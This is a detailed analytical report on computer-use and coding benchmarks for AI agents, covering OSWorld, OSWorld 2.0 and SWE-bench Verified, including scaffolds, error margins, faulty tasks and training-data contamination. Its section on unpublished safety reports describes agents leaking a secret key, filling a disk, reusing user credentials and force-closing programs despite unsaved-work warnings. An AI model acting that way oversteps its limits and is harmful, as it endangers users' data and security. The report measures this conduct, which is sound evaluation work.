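The scaffold affects scores even when the step budget is the same. With 100 steps and a single attempt per task, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 66.0% in Agent S3, 67.1% in UiPath's scaffold, 74.5% in HIPPO Agent and 76.3% in VLAA-GUI. Even small changes to a scaffold can affect the score. In 2026, Anthropic fixed the tool in its own scaffold that lets the model zoom in on part of the screen, and let the model produce more text per turn. Its self-reported score for Claude Mythos Preview rose from 79.6% to 85.4%.

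A similar benchmark for Apple computers suggests that such gains can come from a scaffold's ready-made recipes for common chores. Help Net Security's *macOS is becoming a proving ground for AI agents* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6 completed 73.7% of the tasks in OpenClaw, a scaffold with such recipes, and 39.2% with only screenshots, mouse and keyboard. On tasks without a matching recipe, OpenClaw's advantage disappeared, and most models did worse in it than in the plain setup. OSWorld's tasks have been public since 2024, so a scaffold's developer could write recipes for them, deliberately or not.

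Repeated attempts lifted the December record past the human baseline. Simular's method runs several agents on the same task and selects the best result. With GPT-5, Agent S3 averaged 62.6% over ten single-attempt runs and scored 69.9% when it chose among ten attempts. With Claude Opus 4.5, it scored 66.0% from one attempt. The record 72.6% came from ten attempts using both Opus 4.5 and GPT-5, so a little of the gain over a single attempt may be due to the second model.

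The human testers' score did not come from choosing among ten attempts. Making that choice is a legitimate technique, and it works well in a virtual machine that a program can reset. It would be much harder on a real computer, where the first attempt may do something that can't be undone, such as sending an email.

An agent that solves a task once may fail when it retries the same task unchanged. In the macOS tests, the best setup solved 85.2% of tasks at least once in four tries, but 58.6% in all four. According to the survey *The Horizon Gap* (2026), *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* attributes such failures to chance events during execution, ambiguity in the task and variation in the agent's behaviour.

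### What passing the baseline means

A benchmark is a sample of tasks, and another sample of the same kind would give a slightly different score. If a system's true success rate is p and it attempts n tasks, the standard error of its score is

√(p(1 − p)/n)

With p = 0.72 and n = 361, the standard error is 2.4 percentage points, which gives a 95% margin of about 4.6 points either way. The students' 72.36% is therefore compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 68% to 77%. Simular's 72.6% exceeded the students' score by a quarter of a point, or about one task out of 369.

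The agent's score also has a margin of error, so a convincing lead must be larger than 4.6 points. If we treat the two results as independent, an agent needs about 78.6% to be significantly above the baseline. OpenAPA, a scaffold running Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored just below that on 17 April 2026, with 78.3%. Three days later Holo3 averaged 80.4% over two runs. By this measure, agents passed the baseline four months after Simular's announcement. A task-by-task comparison would be more precise, because people and agents faced mostly the same tasks, but it requires each tester's results.

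The students also worked on the original 2024 tasks, which had faults, while the agents worked on the repaired ones. XLANG Lab kept the old human figure when it published the new version. If the repairs would have helped people as much as they helped the four systems compared above, the human baseline would be between 73% and 80%. Against 80%, an agent would need about 85.5% for a significant lead, and both Claude Fable 5 and Intelligence-Indeed Agent score higher than that. The exact date when agents passed the human baseline is therefore uncertain, but by August 2026 the best agents were ahead on any reasonable reading.

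The testers were newcomers, so the agents' lead over them doesn't show how agents compare with experienced users. It also doesn't account for the time an agent needs or the mistakes it makes along the way.

### What Epoch AI found in the tasks

Epoch AI reviewed OSWorld's tasks to assess what a near-perfect score would mean. One reviewer went through every task and the other checked a random sample. The percentages count tasks on which both agreed.

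Using the routes from *OSWorld-Human*, Epoch AI found that the median OSWorld task, such as filling the background of an open picture with green, takes six actions. About 12% of tasks need more than 20 actions and 5% more than 50. Longer tasks include marking a stack of multiple-choice exams and entering the results in a spreadsheet (104 actions). An agent that performs one action per step could not finish these within the original budget of 15 steps.

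Much of OSWorld requires little use of the graphical interface. About 15% of the tasks need only a terminal, and in another 30% an agent can replace most of the intended clicking with a short Python script. For example, a model that programs well can fill every blank cell in a table with the value above it by editing the file directly, instead of working in the spreadsheet as a person would.

The verified leaderboard records whether a system has a separate channel for running code, but a system without one can still run code. Epoch AI observed Claude Sonnet 4, in a scaffold without such a channel, install software packages and use them to fill in a spreadsheet. Skill with scripts may matter more for risk than skill with the graphical interface, but the score combines the two, so a rise doesn't show which improved.

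OSWorld also tests how well agents interpret ambiguous instructions. One task asks for the first textbox on a slide to be aligned to the right. This could mean moving the box or moving the text inside it, and on some slides several boxes are grouped, so it is also unclear which is first. One of the two reviewers thought the task hopelessly ambiguous, while the other chose the interpretation that the checker accepts. Epoch AI noticed that people who knew the conventions of slides or code found fewer instructions unclear, so OSWorld partly measures familiarity with what office workers usually mean.

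It also argued from the human baseline that at most 28% of tasks can be ambiguous. That does not quite follow, because a student may have correctly guessed what an ambiguous instruction meant.

About 10% of the tasks have errors serious enough to make them invalid, which Epoch AI considers normal for AI benchmarks. The errors run in both directions:

- A task about prices in a table has the wrong reference answer (24.93, where the reviewers calculated 25.27).
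- A car rental task names only the dates, but its checker insists on pickup and return at noon.
- A request to "zoom out a little bit" on a spreadsheet passes even if the agent shrinks it to an unreadable 10%.
- One user asks what to do about an unwanted start page, and the checker fails an agent that simply answers.

Another 10% or so of the tasks depend on live websites. In one, the checker looks for elements at exact positions in a TripAdvisor page, so any redesign would make the task unsolvable. The maintainers also kept editing after the July 2025 release, and by the time of the review they had changed another 10% of the instructions. Epoch AI calls this practice highly unusual for a benchmark of this kind. Each correction improves the benchmark but can also raise later models' scores without any gain in ability.

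A score of 90.2% leaves about 35 failures on 361 tasks, and the 10% of tasks that Epoch AI found faulty comes to about 36. These may not be the same tasks, because some faulty tasks pass every agent and the maintainers may have fixed others since. Still, many of the remaining failures may come from errors in the benchmark. Qian (2026), in *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, judged 15.3% of 150 failing verdicts from five benchmarks to be wrong. A rise from 90% to 95% could therefore reflect tuning to OSWorld's checkers as much as better computer use.

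### Computer use at 90%

The scores reflect real improvement. The fairest evidence comes from one developer's models, tested alone on the repaired tasks with 100 steps and one attempt per task. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, scored 35.6%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 62.9%, Claude Sonnet 4.6 72.1%, and Claude Fable 5, from June 2026, 86.0%. Later edits to the tasks may account for a few points of this 50-point rise, but hardly for all of it.

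OSWorld scores are a poor guide to speed. Abhyankar and colleagues found that the leading agents of mid-2025 took 1.4 to 2.7 times as many steps as necessary. One agent needed 12 minutes to double-space two paragraphs, which takes a typical user less than 30 seconds. Calls to the language model to plan and to review the last action took up at least three quarters of the time.

One measure combines success with efficiency by weighting each completed task by the ratio of necessary to actual steps, so a six-step task finished in 12 steps counts as half. Agent S2 with Gemini 2.5 fell from 41.4% to 28.2% on this measure, and to 17.4% when grouped actions counted as one step.

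Those agents are old now, but the question is still useful when accuracy no longer distinguishes systems. *cua-speedrun* (2026) compares agents on OSWorld by time and cost as well as success. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) makes a more general argument using another benchmark, CORE-Bench. It shows that a task set can still reveal differences in consistency and efficiency after it stops ranking agents by accuracy.

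Grading intermediate steps also recovers some information. *OSWorld-Pro* (Dong, 2026) divides more than 300 desktop tasks into over 2,800 subgoals and has language models judge each one. Claude Opus 5 scores 75.7% on this benchmark, compared with 83.4% on OSWorld itself. The lower score is surprising because partial credit normally raises scores. Perhaps the agent sometimes reaches the right end state without completing the expected subgoals, or perhaps the judges are stricter than the original checkers.

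OSWorld scores can now give little further warning of risk. They showed that agents had learned to do short, routine work on an ordinary computer, and *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario of rapid AI progress, used them as milestones. An agent that could work for hours without help would score about the same as one that could only manage a few minutes, because few of the tasks take longer than that. In June 2026 the maintainers released a replacement, *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), whose tasks take an agent more than 250 steps on average, compared with fewer than 30 in the original.

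## OSWorld 2.0: a longer and harder replacement

Claude Opus 4.8 scored 83.5% on the repaired OSWorld, but XLANG Lab thought the score overstated how well agents could use a desktop computer. In *OSWorld 2.0*, the lab and its collaborators argue that the original tasks were too short and too narrow. Few tasks involved more than two programs, and an agent could pass by completing one self-contained action. It rarely had to carry information through a long job, where an early mistake can ruin the result.

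### Longer tasks on self-hosted sites

OSWorld 2.0 has 108 tasks. A skilled person would need about 1.6 hours for the median task and more than an hour for 69.6% of the tasks. Claude Opus 4.7, taking one action per step, averaged 318 steps per task.

Changes to live websites had broken many of the old tasks, so the lab now hosts 31 sites itself, including stand-ins for Gmail, Slack and online banking. Most have invented names, such as MailHub for Gmail, so that an agent that closes a tab does not end up on the real site. Agents can still search the open web.

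Each task starts in a workspace that already contains consistent files, old messages and account records. In 10 tasks, emails or chat messages arrive while the agent is working and change what it has to do. Six tasks test whether the agent notices that something is missing or wrong and asks the user about it. Another language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, plays the user and answers only from facts that the task's author supplied.

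The checker compares the final state with a list of checkpoints, an average of 27 per task. A checkpoint might be one correct field on a form or a file saved in the right format. Ordinary code checks most of them. A language model judges the rest, such as whether an edited image looks right, and these account for 11.5% of the total score.

Long tasks give a checker more chances to err, so the lab audited for both undeserved passes and undeserved failures. People and coding agents looked for ways to pass without doing the work. For example, if a task asks for the shortest walking route and the checker tests only the stops along the way, a driving route would pass. The lab also looked for correct answers that failed over harmless formatting differences. Two people completed each task, and several leading agents attempted it.

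About 90% of the tasks, which the lab describes as authentic professional work, came from a small group of annotators it had trained. They learned unfamiliar programs from tutorials and by trying them out. Interviews with practitioners produced good ideas but were expensive to repeat, so they yielded few tasks. The benchmark may therefore miss things that only someone in the job would know to ask for.

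### An expense claim in 493 steps

In one task, the user has attended a machine learning conference and given a talk at Stanford, and wants the agent to claim the costs. The employer's reimbursement guide is already open. In the run the lab describes, the agent first scrolled through the guide to find the account code for each type of expense, then opened the inbox, which held receipts for the conference, the flights and two Airbnb stays. One receipt listed $1,846.00 for four nights, followed by a service fee, taxes and the $2,353.99 total that belonged on the claim.

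The form also required an employee number and a cost centre, which appeared in none of these documents. The agent found them in an old expense report at step 139. At step 249 it checked the receipts against the user's bank transactions, and at step 274 it wrote a short program to assemble three evidence documents. It did not start filling in the form until step 290, so a 300-step limit would have stopped it soon after. A new email that changes the claim can also arrive during the task, and the task contains an inconsistency that the agent should raise with the user.

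The agent submitted the claim at step 492 of the 500 allowed and scored 76%. It had used the wrong location for a daily allowance and left some images out of the attachments. Under binary scoring, which requires passing every checkpoint, the run counts as a failure. An accounts department might well return the claim, but the employee could probably correct it in a few minutes.

### Binary and partial scores at launch

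The best system at launch, Opus 4.8 at its maximum reasoning setting, completed 20.6% of tasks and had a partial score of 54.8%. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed 13.0% and had a partial score of 49.5%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed 8.3%, and three Chinese models each completed less than 5%.

The partial score averages over finished and unfinished tasks. Opus 4.8 finished 20.6% of tasks, which contribute 20.6 points of its 54.8. The other 34.2 points come from the remaining 79.4%, on which it averaged about 43%. By the same calculation, GPT-5.5 averaged 42% on the tasks it didn't finish, so nearly all of Opus 4.8's lead came from finishing more tasks.

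That lead was expensive, with Opus 4.8 costing about $72 per task and GPT-5.5 about $25. GPT-5.5 didn't benefit from a larger step budget, completing 13.0% of tasks at 150, 300 and 500 steps. Opus 4.7, restricted to one action per step, rose from 4.6% at 150 steps to 13.9% at 500. Step budgets are hard to compare across systems because some models take several actions in one step. Opus 4.8, for example, fitted 482 actions into 103 steps.

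With only 108 tasks, the margins of error are wide. A score of 20.6% has a standard error of 3.9 percentage points, so its 95% confidence interval runs from about 13% to 28%. If we treat the two runs as independent, Opus 4.8 would need to lead GPT-5.5 by about 10 points for the gap to be significant, but it led by 7.6. For scores near 50%, the margin is more than 9 points either way.

### How the agents failed

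The lab read the agents' trajectories and found that the agents failed more often because they lost track of the task, and seldom because they couldn't click or write code. In one case, the agent had to fill in a purchase order according to rules a manager had posted in a chat channel. While it worked, new messages raised the hardware budget, changed the approved vendor and allowed an exception. Opus 4.7 kept the workbook intact but missed an approval that arrived late. GPT-5.5 edited the file's underlying code directly and overwrote a row it should have left alone.

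Other failures came from timing. A hotel booking site shows a pop-up that keeps moving, so the close button has moved by the time the agent clicks. Agents also checked their work too little. No model spent more than 7% of its effort detecting and repairing its own mistakes.

Some failures probably come from the benchmark itself. The lab had GPT-5.5 label the behaviour in each run and had people check the labels. 46 of GPT-5.5's own 108 runs and 43 of Opus 4.7's were labelled as having a possible mismatch between the state the agent seemed to reach and the state the checker recorded. This category is broad and includes expired sessions, so not all these runs necessarily deserved to pass. But in one visa application, Opus 4.7 noticed that a bank certificate showed $12,000 when the programme cost $18,000, asked for a new certificate and submitted the form, yet lost credit because of a fault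 in the checker. One such fault among 27 checkpoints makes full completion impossible, so the highest achievable binary score may be well below 100%.

Agents also passed tasks without showing the skill the tasks were meant to test. GPT-5.5 reached the required score in a browser game by writing a script that read the screen and pressed the keys. The lab considers some of the tasks with moving screens impossible for an agent that works from separate screenshots, but GPT-5.5 completed three of the six.

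### Human times without a human success rate

XLANG Lab published human completion times for the new tasks but no success rate. The median of 1.6 hours is approximate, because two annotators gave a time range for each task, such as 10 to 30 minutes, and the lab combined the midpoints. People evidently can do the tasks, since two people completed each one during the audits. But they were testing the tasks, and the lab revised or removed those that caused trouble. Nobody has measured how many of the new tasks a newcomer would complete at the first attempt, as was done with students for the original OSWorld.

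That share could be far below 100%. If a careful office worker gets each checkpoint right 98% of the time, and mistakes are independent, the chance of getting all 27 right is 0.98²⁷, or about 58%. Real mistakes tend to cluster, which would raise the figure, but an agent's binary score on OSWorld 2.0 is probably closer to human performance than a comparison with 100% suggests. Because human performance is uncertain, no one can yet claim that an agent has passed the human level on this benchmark.

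GPT-5.5 completed 24% of tasks that take people less than 45 minutes and Opus 4.7 completed 20%, but neither completed any of the 17 longest tasks. Many short tasks were also hard for agents. The lab called a task hard for agents if five models averaged below 30% on it, and easy if they averaged above 70%. Of the tasks that take people under half an hour, 44.4% were hard for agents and 11.1% were easy.

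These percentages are based on very few tasks. Only 25 tasks take less than 45 minutes, so the 11.1% must be one task out of 9 or two out of 18. The five models also seem to include two weak ones that average about 22%, so a task can easily count as hard. The moving pop-up is more convincing evidence. A person closes it without thinking, while an agent that looks, reasons for several seconds and then clicks will usually miss. How long a task takes a person is therefore only a limited guide to how soon agents will manage it.

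### The scores since June

XLANG Lab announced the benchmark on 26 June 2026 and said that OpenAI and Meta had already used it on their newest models. By 3 September, according to Yutori's *OSWorld 2.0 Leaderboard* (2026), the lab had not updated its own leaderboard since 25 June. Later scores come mostly from the models' developers and from Snorkel AI, a data company that helped build the benchmark. The table shows how much the test conditions behind these scores differ.

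| System | Who ran it | Tasks | Binary | Partial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | XLANG Lab | June release | 13.0% | 49.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | XLANG Lab | June release | 20.6% | 54.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Snorkel AI | Not stated | 27.3% | 62.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Snorkel AI | Not stated | 31.4% | 68.3% |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | Meta | August release | 32.0% | 66.9% |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | August release, offline subset | Not given | 72.6% |
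| Claude Fable 5.1 | Anthropic | August release, modified | 41.7% | 77.9% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Not stated | Not stated | 44.3% | 77.7% |

The last row is the top entry on Snorkel AI's *OSWorld 2.0* board in late November 2026, with a binary score of 44.33%. No whole number of passes out of 108 gives that score (47 would give 43.52% and 48 would give 44.44%), but 43 out of 97 does. Similarly, second-placed Muse Spark 1.3 has 39.25%, which matches 42 out of 107.

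Some runs probably ended without a valid score and dropped out of the count. At launch, XLANG Lab excluded one Opus 4.7 run that had no score and divided by 107. If the missing tasks count as failures, Opus 5 has 39.8% and Muse Spark 1.3 has 38.9%, and the five-point lead shrinks to one task. A few scores, such as 27.34% for GPT-5.6 Sol, don't match any whole number of passes out of 108 tasks or fewer and are probably averages over several runs.

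Snorkel's board also lists Opus 5 twice with the same settings, at 44.33% and 31.43%, without explaining the difference. Different task versions could account for much of it. XLANG Lab publishes corrections as new, dated releases and leaves the old ones unchanged. This is an improvement on the original OSWorld, whose maintainers edited tasks in place. The lab warns that scores are comparable only within one release.

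Anthropic's scores for the same models rose on a later release of the benchmark. According to Steel.dev, Anthropic first reported partial scores of 70.6% for Opus 5 and 66.1% for Claude Fable 5. Vellum, a software company that reproduced Anthropic's later table, gives 75.4% and 72.9% on the August release. These rises of 5 and 7 points may not come from XLANG Lab's corrections alone, because Anthropic stated that its run of Fable 5.1 on that release used modified tasks and grading.

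OpenAI's 72.6% for GPT-6 Astra is a partial score, so it isn't comparable with Opus 5's binary score of 44.3%. Opus 5's partial score in that same run was 77.7%. Astra's figure is its best result at any reasoning setting and covers only the tasks that work offline. The fairest comparison is with the 70.2% that OpenAI's launch table gives Opus 5 on those offline tasks, which puts Astra 2.4 points ahead. Steel.dev lists no binary score for Astra, so its share of finished tasks is unknown.

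Trackers differ on which score to show. Epoch AI charts the binary score, while Steel.dev ranks systems by partial score because it separates them better. A reader could therefore see agents at about 40% on one site and approaching 80% on the other, and both figures would be correct.

### How quickly the headroom is going

OSWorld 2.0 restored much of the room for improvement. Models that scored around 80% on the first version completed 13% to 21% of the new tasks. Five months later, on the most favourable figures, agents had raised the best binary score from 20.6% to 44.3%, which closed 30% of the gap between the launch record and 100%. On the partial score, they had closed half of the gap. With the lower of Opus 5's two results on Snorkel's board, the binary score is 31.4%, and the shares fall to 14% and 30%. The rise to 44.3% is clearly statistically significant, but the rise to 31.4%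 falls just short. The launch record also understated the best models of the time, because the lab did not test Fable 5, which Anthropic released that same month.

Independent tests support the high partial scores. In *cua-speedrun*, Carnegie Mellon researchers ran GPT-6 Astra on 52 of the OSWorld 2.0 tasks, and it got a partial score of 75.0% at its high reasoning setting and 76.9% at the next setting up. At the high setting, Astra took about 15 minutes per task and cost $7.39, roughly a tenth of Opus 4.8's cost at launch, though on a different selection of tasks. Astra also scored over 90% on two other recent benchmarks, one built around long tasks, and the researchers called for harder benchmarks.

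The partial score will probably stop being useful first. At the pace since June, it would pass 90% in early 2027, and by then faulty checkpoints could account for much of the remaining gap. The binary score has more room to rise and is closer to what a user wants, a finished job. But with only 108 tasks, it can reliably show only large improvements, and nobody knows how high a flawless agent would score.

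### The unpublished safety reports

Some tasks also have a safety report, which the lab keeps separate from the score. It covers eight checks for damage that a completed task can hide. Four check whether the agent exposed planted passwords or keys, filled up the disk, damaged the user's documents or left unwanted processes running. The other four look for weakened security, such as new administrator rights. In one run, an agent copied a project to a code-sharing site together with a secret key. In another, an agent saw that the computer had 398 megabytes of free space but downloaded 372 megabytes of audio anyway, which left the disk full.

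XLANG Lab published such examples but no failure rates for the eight checks. Snorkel AI says the audit covers every run and produces its own score, but its leaderboard has no column for that score. Steel.dev and Yutori list no safety results either.

The lab did count other risky behaviour in 216 runs, half by GPT-5.5 and half by Opus 4.7. In about 14% of them, the agent extracted data that the application does not show to users, and in 33% it bypassed the visible interface. Opus 4.7 bypassed the interface in 45 runs, mostly by changing system settings, and GPT-5.5 did so in 27. Much of this may be harmless, since good programmers also prefer scripts to repeated clicking. But in 12 runs the agent reused login credentials from the user's session to act on the site, and in 23 it forcibly closed a program, in one case ignoring warnings about unsaved documents.

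These counts are more useful than an agent's completion rate on expense claims for judging whether it will overstep its instructions when something blocks its way. No leaderboard includes them for Opus 5, Astra or any other model that has since overtaken the two the lab examined.

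## SWE-bench and SWE-bench Verified: fixing real software

Fixing software is closer than filing expense claims to the capabilities that worried Shevlane and colleagues, which include cyber-offence and AI development. Both consist largely of reading and changing code. The best known test of that skill is SWE-bench, which a group led from Princeton University released in October 2023. At launch the best model fixed about 2% of its bugs. By September 2026 the best agent fixed 97% of a cleaned-up subset, SWE-bench Verified. That score needs explaining, because seven months earlier OpenAI had reported faults in about a sixth of the subset.

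### From a bug report to a task

Many open-source projects keep their code on the website GitHub. A user who finds a bug opens an issue, a written report of the problem. A programmer with a fix submits a pull request, a proposed set of changes, and the project's maintainers decide whether to merge it into the main code. Good pull requests also add tests, short programs that run the software and check the result.

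To build *SWE-bench*, Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) gathered about 90,000 pull requests from 12 popular Python projects. They kept the merged ones that resolved an issue and changed the project's tests. They then ran those tests on the code before and after each fix and kept only the cases in which at least one test went from failing to passing, which left 2,294 tasks.

The agent gets the text of the issue and a copy of the project from just before the human fix, but it does not see the tests. Afterward, the checker runs two groups of tests on the changed code. The fail-to-pass tests failed before the human fix and passed after it, so they should show whether the agent fixed the bug. The pass-to-pass tests passed both before and after the human fix, and they check whether the agent broke something else. The median task has 51 pass-to-pass tests. The agent gets credit only if every test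 in both groups passes.

One of the cleaner tasks comes from sympy, a Python library for algebra. A user reported that the function kernS crashed when given the text "(2*x)/(x-1)". The new test calls kernS with that text and checks that it returns the right expression. Most of the work in such a task is finding the fault. The average project has about 3,000 files and 438,000 lines of code, while the average human fix changes 33 lines.

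The first models had no way to search the code. A simple program picked files whose words matched the issue, and the model had to write its changes from those files in one attempt. At one common setting, the program found none of the relevant files in almost half of the tasks. Anthropic's Claude 2 had the best result at launch, 1.96%. When Jimenez and colleagues gave it the right files, it scored 4.8%. More than half of its patches could not be applied because they did not fit the existing code. The launch score was low partly because the models had no proper scaffold, as with GPT-4o on WebArena.

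### Repair times in place of a human baseline

SWE-bench has no human baseline, unlike WebArena and OSWorld, which have rough ones. No one has measured how many of its tasks a group of programmers can solve under the agents' conditions, so "human level" has no direct meaning on it.

Every task comes with a fix that a person wrote and a maintainer accepted, and this fix passes the tests by construction. The people who wrote the fixes therefore in effect score 100%, but they often knew the project, could discuss the problem with others, and in many cases wrote the tests themselves. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) predicts that a typical software engineer would score below 100% but gives no specific figure.

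The other substitute is an estimate of how long each repair should take. Reviewers thought an experienced engineer could finish 39% of the 500 Verified tasks in under 15 minutes and another 52% within an hour. They expected only three to take more than four hours. *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* (Brand and Denain, 2025), a review for Epoch AI, cites a small check in which METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, had engineers attempt six of the tasks. Four were estimated at under 15 minutes, but they took 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes. Six tasks are too few to correct the estimates, but the short ones may be less trivial than their labels suggest.

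### Filtering 1,699 problems down to 500

By mid-2024 OpenAI was using SWE-bench to track how well its models could work on their own, and it suspected that some tasks were impossible. In one, a user reports that the "copy" setting in scikit-learn, a machine learning library, has no effect. The hidden test requires the fix to issue a warning with the exact wording contributors chose in a discussion the agent cannot read.

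OpenAI hired 93 developers with Python experience to screen 1,699 randomly chosen SWE-bench tasks. Three developers reviewed each task separately, grading from 0 to 3 how vague the issue was and how likely the tests were to reject a valid fix. OpenAI used the highest of the three grades and removed any task that received a 2 or 3. The reviewers flagged 38.3% of the tasks for vague descriptions and 61.1% for unfair tests. In total, OpenAI removed 68.3% of the tasks for these or other faults.

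That left about 540 tasks. To reach 500, OpenAI kept as many as it could of the tasks estimated to take more than an hour and chose the rest at random. It released the result, SWE-bench Verified, in August 2024. GPT-4o, in an open-source scaffold called Agentless, completed 33.2% of the Verified tasks, compared with 16% of the original set. The Verified set has a larger share of quick tasks, which raises scores, but scores also rose among tasks of the same estimated length, as one would expect if OpenAI had removed impossible tasks and not just hard ones.

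The screening looked mainly for tests that were too strict. If reviewers noticed that an agent could pass without a proper fix, they could say so in a free-text comment, but they had no grade for it.

### From 33% to 97%

The scores developers reported on SWE-bench Verified climbed quickly and then seemed to stall. The best was 74.9% in August 2025 and 80.9% six months later. Anthropic then reported 93.9% for Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 and 95.5% for Claude Mythos 5 in June.

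The benchmark's maintainers publish their own results on the SWE-bench site. Their full leaderboard accepts any system, including ones that write several fixes and choose among them. Their "bash-only" comparison runs every model in the same plain scaffold, mini-SWE-agent, which gives it little more than a command line. In July 2025, a version of this scaffold with about 100 lines of code reached 65%. In February 2026, the top bash-only score was 76.8%, for Claude Opus 4.5, according to gu-log's *SWE-bench February Exam Results Are In* (2026). That was about four points below the best score any developer had reported.

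Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026) gives the longest independent series, with 88 results, nearly all from mini-SWE-agent. Its score for Claude Opus 4.5 is 76.4%, within two tasks of the maintainers' figure, so the plain setup gives consistent results. The table compares its runs with the developers' figures, which come from Steel.dev's *SWE-bench Verified*, a table in the trade publication R&D World (2026), and *SWE-bench*, a web page that summarises Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview.

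| Model | Developer's own score | Vals AI, plain scaffold |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 80.0% | 75.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 80.6% | 78.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 79.6% | 77.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 80.8% | 78.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 88.6% | 88.6% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 95.0% | 95.0% |

The older models scored 2 to 4 points higher when their developers ran the tests. A developer can choose the prompts, tools and amount of reasoning that suit its model. Some developers also left tasks out. GPT-5's 74.9% covers 477 tasks, because OpenAI could not run the other 23 reliably. Counting all 23 as failures would lower the score to about 71.5%, but that is probably too harsh. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* explains that its own tests omit 16 tasks for similar reasons, though at least one run elsewhere had solved 11 of those.

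By mid-2026 the gap had closed, and the newest models no longer seem to need a special scaffold. The exact matches in the last two rows must be partly luck, since repeated runs usually differ by a few tasks. In Vals AI's tests, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 88.6% in the plain setup and 85.8% in Claude Code, Anthropic's own coding product. GPT-5.5 scored 82.6% in the plain setup and 76.4% in OpenAI's Codex. The products were faster and cheaper, so they may have scored lower because they did less work on each task. Two years earlier, GPT-4's score on an easier subset had ranged from 2.7% to 28.3% depending on the scaffold.

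As of 1 September 2026, the top score reported by Vals AI is 97.0%, for Claude Opus 5. DeepSeek V4 Pro has 96.4% and GPT-5.6 Sol 96.2%. Vals AI has since stopped testing new models on the benchmark because it considers it saturated. Saturated here means that the top scores are near the maximum. There is no human baseline, so we can't tell when models passed human performance.

### The audit of February 2026

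When progress slowed around 80%, OpenAI investigated whether the remaining failures came from the models or the tasks (*Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*, 2026). It had o3, one of its 2025 models, attempt the problems in 64 independent runs, and selected the 138 problems (27.6% of the set) that o3 did not solve consistently. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each of these problems, and another team checked any fault they reported.

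They found serious faults in 82 of the 138 problems (59.4%). In 49 of these, the tests were too narrow because they required details that a correct fix need not have. One such problem comes from pylint, a tool that looks for errors in Python code. A user asks for its diagrams to show the types that programmers declare in their code. The tests try to load a function named get_annotation, which the human fix introduced. The issue never mentions that name, so an agent that solves the problem with a differently named function fails before any test runs.

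In another 26 problems, the tests checked for behavior the issue didn't describe. For example, one SymPy pull request fixed three bugs in a function that finds roots in modular arithmetic. The task describes only the third bug, but the tests cover all three. OpenAI saw models fix the described bug and then fail the tests for the other two. The remaining seven problems had various other faults.

Epoch AI's earlier review was more reassuring. In June 2025 Brand and Denain found 85 tasks that none of the top five systems on the leaderboard had solved. They examined 40, judged 14 invalid, and estimated from this that 5% to 10% of the whole set was faulty. OpenAI started from a larger pool, which included tasks that a model sometimes solved, and assigned more reviewers to each task. It also found a higher rate of faults within its pool, 59% against 35%, which suggests that the two teams judged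 faults by different standards, even though Brand and Denain tried to be strict. Epoch AI now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

### Solutions in the training data

OpenAI's second complaint was contamination. The 12 projects, their issues and fixes, and the benchmark itself are all public. OpenAI had warned in 2024 that models trained on internet text had probably seen some of the tasks.

In 2023, memorization did not seem to matter much. Jimenez and colleagues compared how models did on issues from before 2023 and on later ones, reasoning that a model relying on memory would do better on the older ones. Claude 2 solved 4.87% of the older issues and 4.23% of the newer ones. The researchers also noted that they could keep adding new issues, so that models would always face some from after their training. However, SWE-bench Verified never received new issues. Half of its issues date from 2020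 or earlier, and nearly half come from one project, the web framework Django.

The audit contains two kinds of evidence that things have changed. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests require a new Django parameter called edit_only, which the issue does not clearly ask for. The model's written reasoning shows that it added the parameter because it remembered it from around Django 4.1, which introduced it.

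OpenAI also had GPT-5 question three other models about every task for up to 15 turns, adapting its approach along the way, to test how much of each task they could recall. GPT-5.2 reproduced the exact code change for one Django problem from a fragment of the issue's description. Claude Opus 4.5 named the right file and method for a problem in astropy, an astronomy library, and quoted a code comment word for word. Google's Gemini 3 Flash, given only a task's ID, gave the new line of code and its position in the file.

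These examples prove that all three models had seen some of the tasks, but they are poor evidence of how much this raised the scores. OpenAI picked the most striking cases and did not report how many of the 500 problems each model could recall. The model asking the questions had the answers, although another model checked that it had not revealed too much. A model may also recall a fix that it could have worked out anyway, since some of these fixes are only a line or two long.

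Anthropic tried to measure the effect of memorization on Claude Mythos Preview's scores. A Claude model estimated the probability that each patch was memorized, looking for copied comments and for code too distinctive to be a coincidence. If any compared model's patch for a problem looked memorized, Anthropic removed that problem for all the models. At its reference setting, this removed between 8% and 15% of the problems, depending on the version of SWE-bench. Mythos Preview's lead over Opus 4.6, which was 13.1 points on the Verified set, shrank by at most 3.5 points.

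So most of the lead survived, but Anthropic designed and ran the test for its own product. A detector that looks for copied text will also miss cases where a model has memorised what a fix does but writes it with different code, as GPT-5.2 seems to have done with edit_only. The screen did find that Mythos Preview had probably memorised some of the harder problems.

It isn't clear that knowledge like GPT-5.2's should count against a model, even though it is called "contamination." A programmer who has used Django for years also knows what version 4.1 added. But that knowledge doesn't help with the private company code most programmers work on, so a high score may not carry over to it.

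### What a score above 84% suggests

If 82 of the 500 problems are faulty, an agent that solved all the sound ones and none of the faulty ones would score 83.6%, but every model in Vals AI's top ten scores 92% or more.

Claude Opus 5's score of 97.0% means it passed 485 tasks and failed 15. Even if all 15 failures were on faulty problems, it must have passed 67 of the 82 faulty ones. GPT-5.2 passed 400 tasks by OpenAI's count. If the 31 almost impossible tasks it solved are among the 82, it solved 88% of the sound problems and 38% of the faulty ones. Opus 5 passed 85 more tasks than GPT-5.2, and by the same arithmetic between 36 and 51 of those were faulty. Roughly half of the rise from 80% to 97% would then come from tasks on which, in OpenAI's view, a correct fix is often not enough to pass.

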